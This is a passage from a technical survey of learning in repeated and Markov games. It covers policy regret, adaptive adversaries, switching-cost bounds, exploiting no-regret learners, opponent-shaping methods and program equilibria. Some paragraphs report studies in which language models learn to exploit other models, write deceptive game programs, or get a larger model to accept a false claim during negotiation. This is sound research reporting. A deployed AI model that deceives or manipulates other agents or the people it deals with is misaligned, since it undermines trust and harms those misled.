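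The same thing can happen with a partner who wants to cooperate. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example in which Alice gets 2 points a round if she and Bob both choose the first option or both choose the second. Bob also has a safe option that gives her 1 point whatever she does. He starts with one of the first two options and switches permanently to the safe one if Alice ever fails to match him. If she doesn't know which option he will start with, the best she can do is pick one at random and stick to it, for an average of 1.5 points a round instead of the 2 she could get if she knew.

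An adversary can also defeat a particular learner without holding a grudge. Exp3, one of the selection rules in the previous section, is a version of multiplicative weights for a learner that sees only the payoff of the action it played. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an adversary that calculates Exp3's current probabilities from the learner's past actions and sets each action's loss equal to its probability. Exp3 moves toward playing all k actions equally often and loses about 1/k a round. If a learner kept playing the same action instead, that action's calculated probability would fall toward zero, and so would its loss.

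### Repeating each action in blocks

The impossibility proof requires an adversary with unlimited memory. If payoffs instead depend only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it, the adversary has a memory of m. Tit-for-tat, for example, has a memory of 1.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari's remedy is to divide the game into blocks longer than m. At the start of each block, an ordinary learning rule such as Exp3 chooses an action. The learner plays this action for the whole block, then gives the rule the block's average payoff.

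Against tit-for-tat, blocks of 100 rounds have these average payoffs:

| | After a block of cooperation | After a block of defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for the block | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Defect for the block | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Cooperation is now clearly better in both columns. A learning rule that would learn to defect when choosing an action every round can learn to cooperate when choosing one action per block. It has to learn from the blocks it actually plays, because tit-for-tat's actions during a block of defection do not show what it would have done during a block of cooperation.

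#### Choosing the length of a block

Let τ be the length of a block, and suppose payoffs are between 0 and 1. The policy regret has three parts:

1. The rule makes about T/τ choices. If its external regret over J choices is at most R(J), its regret in terms of block averages is at most R(T/τ). Each block has τ rounds, so this amounts to τR(T/τ) points.
2. In the first m rounds of each block, the adversary still remembers actions from the previous block, so the payoffs may differ from those the learner would have received by always playing the current action. This adds at most m points per block, or mT/τ in total.
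3. If the last block is incomplete, it adds at most τ points.

The policy regret is therefore at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

For Exp3, R(J) is C√J, where C depends on the number of actions. The first term is then C√(τT), which grows with the length of the blocks, while the second term shrinks. They grow at the same rate if τ is proportional to T^(1/3), and both are then proportional to T^(2/3). Here are the values for a million rounds, with C and m both set to 1 for simplicity:

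| Block length | Cost of learning, √(τT) | Cost of changing blocks, T/τ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 103,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 32,623 |

The learner doesn't need to know m, but the guarantee applies only if the blocks are longer than m. If the learner knows m, it can ignore the first m payoffs in each block. The learning rule then needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries.

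*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes experiments with stricter versions of tit-for-tat, which reward a player only after it cooperates two or three times in a row. In the prisoner's dilemma, a planning program called AIξ learned to cooperate with the two-round version but not with the three-round one. Another program, which tries out strategies for longer and longer stretches, learned much more slowly but had no trouble with either version in a second game.

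### Why the learner can't do much better

Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether a better method could beat T^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that almost no improvement is possible for a learner that sees only the payoff of its own action. With k actions, some adversary with a memory of 1 can force a regret of at least roughly

k^(1/3) T^(2/3) / log T

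The adversary is very simple. It fixes the payoffs of all actions in advance, and the learner loses 1 point each time it changes its action.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) had already found the main idea in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*. Suppose the payoffs of two actions rise and fall together in a random walk over T rounds, but one action always pays T^(−1/3) more, which is 0.01 when T is a million. A learner who stays with one action sees only a random walk and can't tell from it whether the other action pays more. It learns about the difference only when it switches, and even then the random step in that round hides most of it.

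The learner needs about T^(2/3) switches, or 10,000 in this example, to find out which action is better, and it loses a point with each switch. If it switches much less often, it can't tell the actions apart and will play the worse one about half the time. It then loses about 5,000 points over the whole game, which is also proportional to T^(2/3).

An ordinary random walk eventually drifts outside any fixed range of payoffs, so this argument did not settle the standard problem. Independent random payoffs would stay in range, but the learner could then estimate each action's average by playing it for one long stretch, with hardly any switching.

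Dekel and colleagues solved this with a random walk whose steps reach back different numbers of rounds. Each round's value is an earlier round's value plus a random step, and the earlier round's number is the current one with the last 1 in its binary form changed to a 0. Round 180 builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128, then 0. The value in round 180 is the sum of only 4 random steps, instead of 180, so the walk stays within a narrow range. In a million-round game, each switch can help the learner compare the actions in at most about 20 rounds, so the learner still has to switch often.

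Leaving out logarithmic factors, the two papers give these growth rates for the best possible guarantee on policy regret:

| Adversary | Learner sees the payoff of every action | Learner sees only its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a cost for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of 1 | Between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of 2 or more, but limited | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
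| Unlimited memory | T | T |

A learner who sees every payoff can compare the actions without switching, which is why switching costs hardly hurt it. But this advantage disappears when the adversary can remember two actions and use them in any way it likes. (The proof of that result allows the range of payoffs to drift over time.)

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settles the best guarantee for a long game with switching costs. Up to a constant factor, it is k^(1/3)T^(2/3) divided by (log(T/k))^(2/3), so simple blocking is slightly worse than necessary. Gan's learner can switch between two actions at a random point within a block, and it gives extra weight to the payoffs just before and after the switch. Slowly drifting payoffs change little in that short time, so the learner can compare the two actions more accurately. This improvement applies to switching costs but not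 to every adversary with a limited memory.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) showed in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that a learner sometimes can't keep both policy regret and external regret low. Low policy regret therefore doesn't guarantee low external regret, even though policy regret is generally harder to keep low.

In a simple version of the example, the learner chooses between two actions, Wait and Grab. If it played Wait in the last two rounds, Wait pays 1/2 and Grab pays 1. Otherwise, both pay 0.

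| Learner's actions | Average payoff | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Wait | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wait, Wait, Grab, repeated | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

A learner that always plays Wait has high external regret because Grab would have earned it 1 in any single round. But it can't earn 1 in every round, since each Grab makes the next two rounds worthless.

No other pattern avoids the conflict. To keep its external regret low, the learner has to play Grab nearly every time Grab would pay, which can happen in at most one round out of three. It therefore averages at most about 1/3, while always playing Wait would average 1/2. To average close to 1/2, it has to play Wait almost all the time, and its external regret is then close to 1/2 a round. (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues' proof says that a learner with low external regret earns almost nothing. The second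 row of the table shows that it can earn 1/3, but the conflict remains.)

#### Opponents that change slowly

The conflict disappears if both players use *stable* learning rules. A rule is stable if changing the opponent's last m actions would change the learner's probabilities only slightly. For multiplicative weights and Exp3, these changes add up to at most about m√T over the whole game.

If the opponent's rule is stable, the opponent would have behaved almost the same way had the learner played differently in the last m rounds. External regret treats the opponent's behavior as fixed, which is then nearly correct. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that each player's policy regret is at most its external regret plus a term proportional to m√T. Tit-for-tat isn't stable, because changing the learner's last action completely changes the opponent's next action.

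The result uses a version of policy regret in which the learner changes only its last m actions before each round, which leaves out the opponent's slower responses. If a learner always played Rock against an opponent using multiplicative weights, the opponent would eventually play Paper almost every time, but a short run of Rock would barely affect its play.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also studied which equilibria play approaches when both players have low regret. If both have low external regret, play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which neither player could gain by switching to a fixed action if the other's behavior stayed the same. If both have low policy regret, play approaches what Arora and colleagues call a *policy equilibrium*, in which neither player could gain by switching once the other's response is taken into account. Every coarse correlated equilibrium can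 arise from a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria lead to play that is not a coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Partners that take longer and longer to adapt

Blocks of a fixed length can fail even against an opponent that always forgives. Loftin and Oliehoek give the example of fictitious play, in which a player chooses the best response to how often the other player has chosen each action. Suppose Bob uses this rule and Alice scores only when their choices match. If she has played the first option 1,000 times, he keeps choosing it until she has played the second more than 1,000 times. Trying the second option for 500 rounds would earn her nothing, although he would eventually switch if she kept going.

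They then asked whether Alice can always learn to cooperate if no mistake is permanent. They assumed that if she sticks to one action forever, her long-run average score doesn't depend on what happened before. But they proved that no learning rule is guaranteed to do as well as the best fixed action, because Bob can keep increasing the time he takes to settle down. In a game where the players score 1 when they choose the same one of three actions, some strategy for Bob makes any learner score at least about 0.056 points a round less than the best fixed action would. With many actions, the gap can approach 0.5.

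### Comparing the learner with better strategies

Limited memory is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. An opponent can play grim trigger by looking back just one round and cooperating only if both players cooperated in it. Once it has responded to a defection, it always sees its own defection in the previous round and defects again, so its own actions effectively store the learner's mistake.

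*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure called Repeated Policy Regret for a learner whose opponent adapts to its play. It compares the learner with the best strategies it could have used, including ones that respond to past actions, while external regret compares it only with the best fixed action. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have low Repeated Policy Regret, although their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

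Liu and colleagues proved that regret against this stronger benchmark can grow in proportion to T if the benchmark strategies can change too quickly, or if either the benchmark strategies or the opponents' strategies can depend on the past without restriction. Their main condition is that players gradually forget the past. If two histories end with the same L rounds, a player's probability of choosing any action must be nearly the same after both, and the difference must shrink exponentially as L grows.

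As stated, this condition also limits how strongly a player can respond to recent rounds. For one of their algorithms, in a two-player game, the probability of an action can vary by a factor of at most 8/7. If the opponent has two actions, its chance of cooperating can change by at most about 7 percentage points, whatever the learner does. Another of their algorithms allows much stronger responses, such as tit-for-tat with occasional random errors, as long as the opponent has a limited memory and changes its strategy slowly.

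## Learners that influence other learners

When a player learns from the past, its opponent can influence its future actions by choosing what to show it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines *opponent shaping* as acting in order to manipulate how another player learns. The shaping player can't see the other's current action, and in some cases it doesn't need to see any of the other's actions.

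### Leading a no-regret learner

In Bagwell's commitment game, the leader can earn almost 5.5 points a round by playing S slightly more than half the time, provided the follower knows it will. A follower that learns from experience doesn't need to be told. Suppose the leader always plays S with probability 51%. The follower then averages 2.49 points from S and 2.47 from C, so each round of C adds 0.02 to its external regret. If it uses multiplicative weights, its regret stays below about 1,770 points over a million rounds, so it can play C in at most about 88,000 of them. The leader therefore averages at least 5.31 points, compared with 4 when both players follow the pure equilibrium.

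Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that in nearly every two-player game, the leader can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. A no-regret learner is one whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The Stackelberg value is the most the leader could earn by committing to a mixed action that the other player knows. The only condition is that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The guarantee can fail with more than one learner, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two in which the leader earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value.

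#### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Some learners let the leader earn even more. This is Deng, Schneider and Sivan's example with slightly simplified numbers (the leader's payoff comes first):

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the leader loses 2. The best commitment earns the leader 0.

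Now suppose the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 behave in roughly this way, and Deng and colleagues call such rules *mean-based*. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner plays next |
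|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The leader gets 0 in each of the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450, for an average of 0.9. Middle would earn the learner 1 point more than Right in each of those last 450 rounds, but the learner avoids Middle because of its poor record in the first half.

The learner's external regret is 0, because it earned 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more. *Swap regret*, a stricter measure, is how much the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained 450 points. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that a learner with low swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action.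 Such a learner's record for Right is empty when it first switches to Right, so Middle's earlier losses don't count there and Middle soon looks better.

Deng and colleagues proved that the leader can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. With two actions, low external regret guarantees low swap regret, so the limit in Bagwell's game is 5.5.

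The leader in the three-action example follows a fixed schedule regardless of what the learner does. The schedule works because the learner responds to the leader's past actions. The leader can calculate the learner's totals from those actions, much as an opponent could keep the pair-counting predictor's counts.

The leader must know the learner's payoffs or experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a family of games in which the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is mean-based. The number grows much more slowly if the learner has low swap regret, even though such a learner is harder to exploit.

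### LOLA: taking the opponent's next step into account

Many learning programs store their strategy as a list of numbers, called parameters, and improve it in small steps. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary, or *naive*, learner changes its parameters in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here δ is the step size, and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁. This rule treats the opponent's strategy as fixed.

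Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a rule called LOLA that drops this assumption. The player expects its opponent to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), and tries to increase its payoff after that step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the player can change its own strategy to influence the opponent's step. Differentiating through that step adds a term to the naive rule:

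θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The new term combines how much the player's strategy affects the opponent's next step with how much the player gains when the opponent's strategy changes.

A small example shows the effect. In a long prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q in every round. The player cooperates with probability a after the opponent cooperates, and never after it defects. Ignoring the first round, their average payoffs are:

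- player: V₁ = 1 + 4q − aq − aq²
- opponent: V₂ = 1 − q + 4aq − aq²

Suppose a and q are both 0.5. Raising a by 0.01 lowers the player's payoff by 0.0075 points a round, so a naive learner lowers a. But a higher a also makes cooperation more rewarding for the opponent. If η is 0.1, the opponent's next step raises q by 0.053 instead of 0.050. The extra 0.003 adds 0.009 points a round to the player's payoff, more than the 0.0075 lost, so LOLA raises a.

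#### Results in two repeated games

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, two naive learners averaged −1.98, so they defected almost all the time. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and their strategies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time.

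In repeated matching pennies, two naive learners never settled on the half-and-half equilibrium, but two LOLA learners reached it 99% of the time. One interpretation is that a LOLA learner takes into account that if it exploits the opponent's current bias, it will itself be easier to exploit after the opponent's next learning step.

When a LOLA learner played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner averaged −1.54. Each player does better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever rule the other uses.

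### Strategies, past actions and what shaping requires

In these experiments, LOLA has access to the opponent's parameters, and so to the opponent's current strategy. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the opponent's past actions. It searches for the parameters that make those actions most likely and uses them in place of the real ones.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tested two versions of LOLA in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of color. LOLA learners took their own color about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Even the version that estimates parameters has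 to assume how the opponent learns and what its payoffs are.

#### Learning to shape over many games

LOLA also accounts for only the opponent's next update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats a whole repeated game as one move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the opponent updates its strategy and M-FOS picks its next one. M-FOS learns by trial and error which choices bring the highest total payoff over 100 updates, without a model of how the opponent learns.

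In the same prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent was cooperating, then switched back and forth between defecting and a strategy close to *extortion*. Extortion makes cooperation the opponent's best response but gives the extorting player most of the benefit. The naive learner adjusted too slowly to protect itself.

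In this test, M-FOS had access to both players' previous strategies, so it did not rely on past actions alone. In the Coin Game, it had to use records of earlier play instead. It still scored 44.3 against an ordinary learner, which scored −24.6. SHAPER, a simpler successor, uses a single network whose memory carries over from one game to the next.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method that trains a network to act as a learning rule. The network takes the player's own payoffs and both players' past actions as input and computes how to change the player's strategy. The player updates its strategy after each 20-round match.

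In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating 92.9% of the time and DUOS only 16.4%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation in the first experiment depended on how DUOS changed its strategy over time.

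The naive learner in this experiment could read DUOS's strategy at every update, while DUOS saw only actions. The naive learner still lost, because it treated DUOS's strategy as fixed.

| Method | What it uses about the opponent during play |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Current strategy, payoffs and an assumed learning rule |
| LOLA with an estimated opponent | Past actions, payoffs and an assumed learning rule |
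| M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma | Previous strategy |
| M-FOS in the Coin Game | Past play |
| SHAPER and DUOS | Past actions |

DUOS needs more information about its opponents during training. In the Coin Game, it did not learn to shape any opponent and ended up with an ordinary learning rule.

### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model can shape another. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and they played five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. The opponent's prompt contained the rules and the result of the previous round. The shaper's prompt also contained a count of how often each combination of actions had occurred. The opponent's parameters changed after every game, while the shaper's changed only after all five, so the shaper learned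 from the effects of several opponent updates.

After 200 to 300 rounds of training, the researchers had each pair play 100 more games. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

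In chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, and both going straight is the worst result. In the stag hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Shaping helped both players in this game because their interests agreed. In another test, using the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got an extra reward when both players cooperated, and both learned to cooperate.

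An opponent that ignored the record and tossed a coin would have averaged 0 in matching pennies, instead of losing nearly every round. Deng and colleagues' limit for zero-sum games doesn't apply here, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee low regret. Giving one ordinary learner a summary of past actions did not have the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come only from its longer record. The study tested only one small model, which answered with a single word each time.

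#### Training models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used shaping to make cooperation stable rather than to exploit the opponent. They first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model learned to increase its own payoff. All of them became greedy in all three games tested.

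The researchers then used Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the player's average. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a high advantage for the player. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the other player's advantage from the action by the player's own recent advantages. The result resembles tit-for-tat. When the player has been doing well, training reinforces actions that help the other player, and when it has been doing badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the other player.

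With this method, copies of Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 2.96 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and the method failed on a model from another family, Olmo 3. It also requires the other player's advantages, but only during training.

The researchers also tested whether a new learner could exploit the trained model in Trust-and-Split, a game in which players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins ten times as much. A learner trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, gradually increased its share. It sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, and the larger model accepted this. A learner trained the same way against a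 fixed Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate.

### When both players try to shape

LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is wrong when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant", because each player tries to shape the other without adapting to the other's shaping. Two LOLA learners still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. But in a version of chicken in which each player loses 100 points in a crash, Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA learners averaged −85.96 because each kept going straight to teach the other to swerve.

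A player could instead assume that its opponent uses LOLA, but the opponent could then make the same assumption, and so on. Foerster and colleagues found no benefit from taking this reasoning one step further. Against an ordinary LOLA learner in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that took the extra step averaged −1.17, while a second ordinary LOLA learner would have averaged −1.04.

M-FOS avoids the problem because it does not model the other player's learning. Lu and colleagues first trained it against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS players. Two M-FOS players trained this way averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, which is almost full cooperation.

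Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, proposed an explanation for how players that shape each other come to cooperate, and Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested it one step at a time. The Google researchers used sequence models, the type of network behind language models, in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds:

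1. They trained a model against many fixed strategies. It learned to work out which kind of opponent it was facing and to adapt during the game.
2. They froze this model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned to extort it, by rewarding cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating.
3. They trained two extorting models against each other. Each now faced an opponent that rewarded cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

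Models also learned to cooperate without separate steps when they played half their games against fixed strategies and half against another learning model. Cooperation disappeared when they played only against the other learning model. Telling each model which opponent it was facing, including the exact strategy of any fixed one, also led to mutual defection. A model that already knows its opponent doesn't have to adapt during the game, so the other model has no learning to influence.

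Cooperation between shapers still depends on the game and on how they were trained. DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken it repeatedly crashed into M-FOS and SHAPER. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against naive learners.

### Programs that read each other's code

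Shaping works by changing what the opponent will do later. If players can read each other's current strategies before acting, they can cooperate even in a single round.

Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004. Each player submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's source code as input before choosing an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Consider a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, a player who can submit this program or one of two simpler ones earns:

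| Player's program | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other cooperates only with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate only with copies | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If both players submit the third program, each gets 3. A player who submitted any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so this is an equilibrium.

Seeing the other player's action wouldn't help the players cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but reading its program does, because each player's choice of program affects how the other program acts. The players must also be unable to replace their programs after reading each other's code, because otherwise each would switch to one that defects.

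Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium of the original game is preserved if each player submits a program that ignores its input and plays its equilibrium action.

Comparing text is fragile because one extra space causes defection. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but two programs that do this would run each other forever. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an alternative called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different.

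Program equilibria can also support unequal outcomes. In general, they can produce any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Without readable programs, players usually need a repeated game to reach such outcomes.

#### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' names. It got 84% right after they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Models made more mistakes on strategies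 that randomize.

The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, write programs that played each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, and the models could rewrite their programs between matches. Some copies had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to use deception where it would help. The copies told to use deception wrote programs with feints and more attempts at exploitation, but they did not score much higher than their opponents.

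When writing a program, a model could read only the code its opponent had used in the previous match, but the program it submitted could read the opponent's current code. Each match was also a repeated game, so cooperation could have come from ordinary reciprocity as well as from reading code.

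## Markov games: seeing the opponent's strategy, its actions or nothing

Publishing a program's code reveals its strategy before play. An opponent could also reveal its strategy afterward, by showing what it would have done in every situation. In rock-paper-scissors, this would add little to a record of the opponent's actions, because a learner who has seen the opponent's action already knows what each of the learner's own actions would have earned. Seeing the strategy can add a lot in a game where actions also change the state, because a different action could have led to a situation that never came up, and the record doesn't show what the opponent would have done there.

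Suppose a learner enters either a left room or a right room and plays matching pennies there against an opponent who may use a different strategy in each room. If the learner goes left and sees the opponent play Heads, it knows what it would have earned in that room with either Heads or Tails, but not what the opponent would have done in the right room.

Researchers who study learning in Markov games usually divide play into K episodes of H steps each. At every step, both players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The learner gets a payoff between 0 and 1, and the next state depends on the current state, both actions and chance. Unlike the players in the Big Match, the learner doesn't know at first how actions change the state.

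Unlike a Markov strategy, a *general strategy* can use everything that has happened earlier in the episode. Write V(μ, ν) for the learner's expected total payoff in an episode when it uses strategy μ and the opponent uses ν. If they use μₖ and νₖ in episode k, the learner's external regret is

max over μ of Σ V(μ, νₖ) − Σ V(μₖ, νₖ)

### When the opponent reveals its strategy

In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) studied a learner who sees the opponent's complete strategy at the end of each episode. The opponent can use any general strategy and change it between episodes. The learner can still keep its regret relative to the best Markov strategy roughly proportional to √K, where K is the number of episodes.

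Their algorithm, OP-EXP3, is a form of multiplicative weights that treats each deterministic Markov strategy as a single action:

1. The learner draws a strategy with probability proportional to its weight and plays it for the whole episode.
2. The opponent reveals the strategy it used.
3. The learner estimates what every strategy on its list would have earned against it. To do this, it uses its records of how often each pair of actions in each state has led to each next state. It adds a bonus for pairs it has rarely seen.
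4. It increases the weights of the strategies with the best estimates and updates its records.

The bonus encourages the learner to explore. If a path looks good only because of the bonus, the learner will tend to try it, and the bonus shrinks as the learner discovers the path's true value.

With 10 states, 20 steps and 2 actions for the learner, the list of strategies has 2²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰. But regret depends on this number only through its logarithm. If the learner already knew how actions change the state, the standard guarantee for multiplicative weights would limit its expected regret to about 167,000 points in a million episodes, or 0.17 points per episode out of a possible 20.

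No computer could update 10⁶⁰ weights, and a much faster method probably doesn't exist. Liu, Wang and Jin proved that no algorithm can combine low regret with a reasonable running time unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem in the class NP, which few computer scientists believe. The result holds even if the learner knows the rules of the game and the opponent picks from a small, known set of Markov strategies.

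#### Competing with strategies that use history

Seeing the opponent's strategy after each episode isn't always enough to compete with general strategies. In one example, both players choose 0 or 1 at each step, and the learner gets 1 point if its last action matches the opponent's. The opponent chooses a new random sequence of 0s and 1s before every episode, so no learner can average more than 1/2.

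The best general strategy in hindsight would earn nearly 1,000 points over 1,000 episodes, compared with about 500 for the learner. With 20 steps, the opponent's first 19 actions can form 524,288 different sequences, so almost every episode will begin differently, and a strategy can list each beginning with the action that followed it. This list is useless for predicting new episodes. The learner's regret is therefore high because the standard of comparison is unreasonable, not because the learner made a mistake.

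A learner can compete with general strategies if the opponent uses only a few different strategies. The learner then needs to consider only best responses to mixtures of the strategies it has seen so far.

### When the learner sees only actions

If the opponent reveals its actions but not its strategy, even competing with the best Markov strategy can take exponentially long. Liu, Wang and Jin proved that for some games and opponents, regret grows at least in proportion to

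min(K, 2ᴴ)

The opponent doesn't even have to change its strategy. The proof shows that an opponent who remembers the whole episode can imitate an environment with a hidden state:

1. Start with a problem that has no opponent. The learner is in a good state or a bad state but cannot see which. It starts in the good one and has four actions at each step. One secret action keeps it in the good state, and any other moves it permanently to the bad one. The two states look the same until the last step, when the good state pays 1 and the bad state pays 0.
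2. Turn each step of this problem into two steps of a Markov game. In the first, only the learner's action matters, and the next state records it. In the second, only the opponent's action matters, and it determines what the learner sees next.
3. The opponent remembers everything the learner has done in the episode, so it can work out how likely each observation would be in the original problem. It chooses its actions with those probabilities. Here, this means showing the same thing every time until the end, and then giving the learner 1 point if all its actions were correct.
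4. The learner now faces exactly the same problem as before. Seeing the opponent's actions doesn't help, because they contain the same information as the states the learner sees anyway.
5. The only way to find the secret sequence is to guess all of it, because a failed attempt doesn't show which action was wrong.

The sequence works like the combination of a lock. The learner would be competing with a simple Markov strategy that plays the right action at each step.

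With H = 20, the bound is 2²⁰, or about a million, up to a constant factor. A game of 20 steps has room for 10 steps of the original problem, with 9 secret actions to guess, so this particular lock has 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations. If the learner tries a new combination in each episode until it finds the right one, its expected regret is:

| Episodes | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 998 |
| 10,000 | About 9,800 |
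| 100,000 | About 81,000 |
| 1,000,000 | About 131,000 |

For the first several thousand episodes, the learner does little better than if it had never won. Its regret stops growing once it finds the combination, but longer episodes quickly make finding it impractical. A 40-step game can contain a lock with about 275 billion combinations.

If the opponent revealed its strategy, one episode would be enough, because the strategy specifies how the opponent responds to every possible sequence, including the one that earns the reward.

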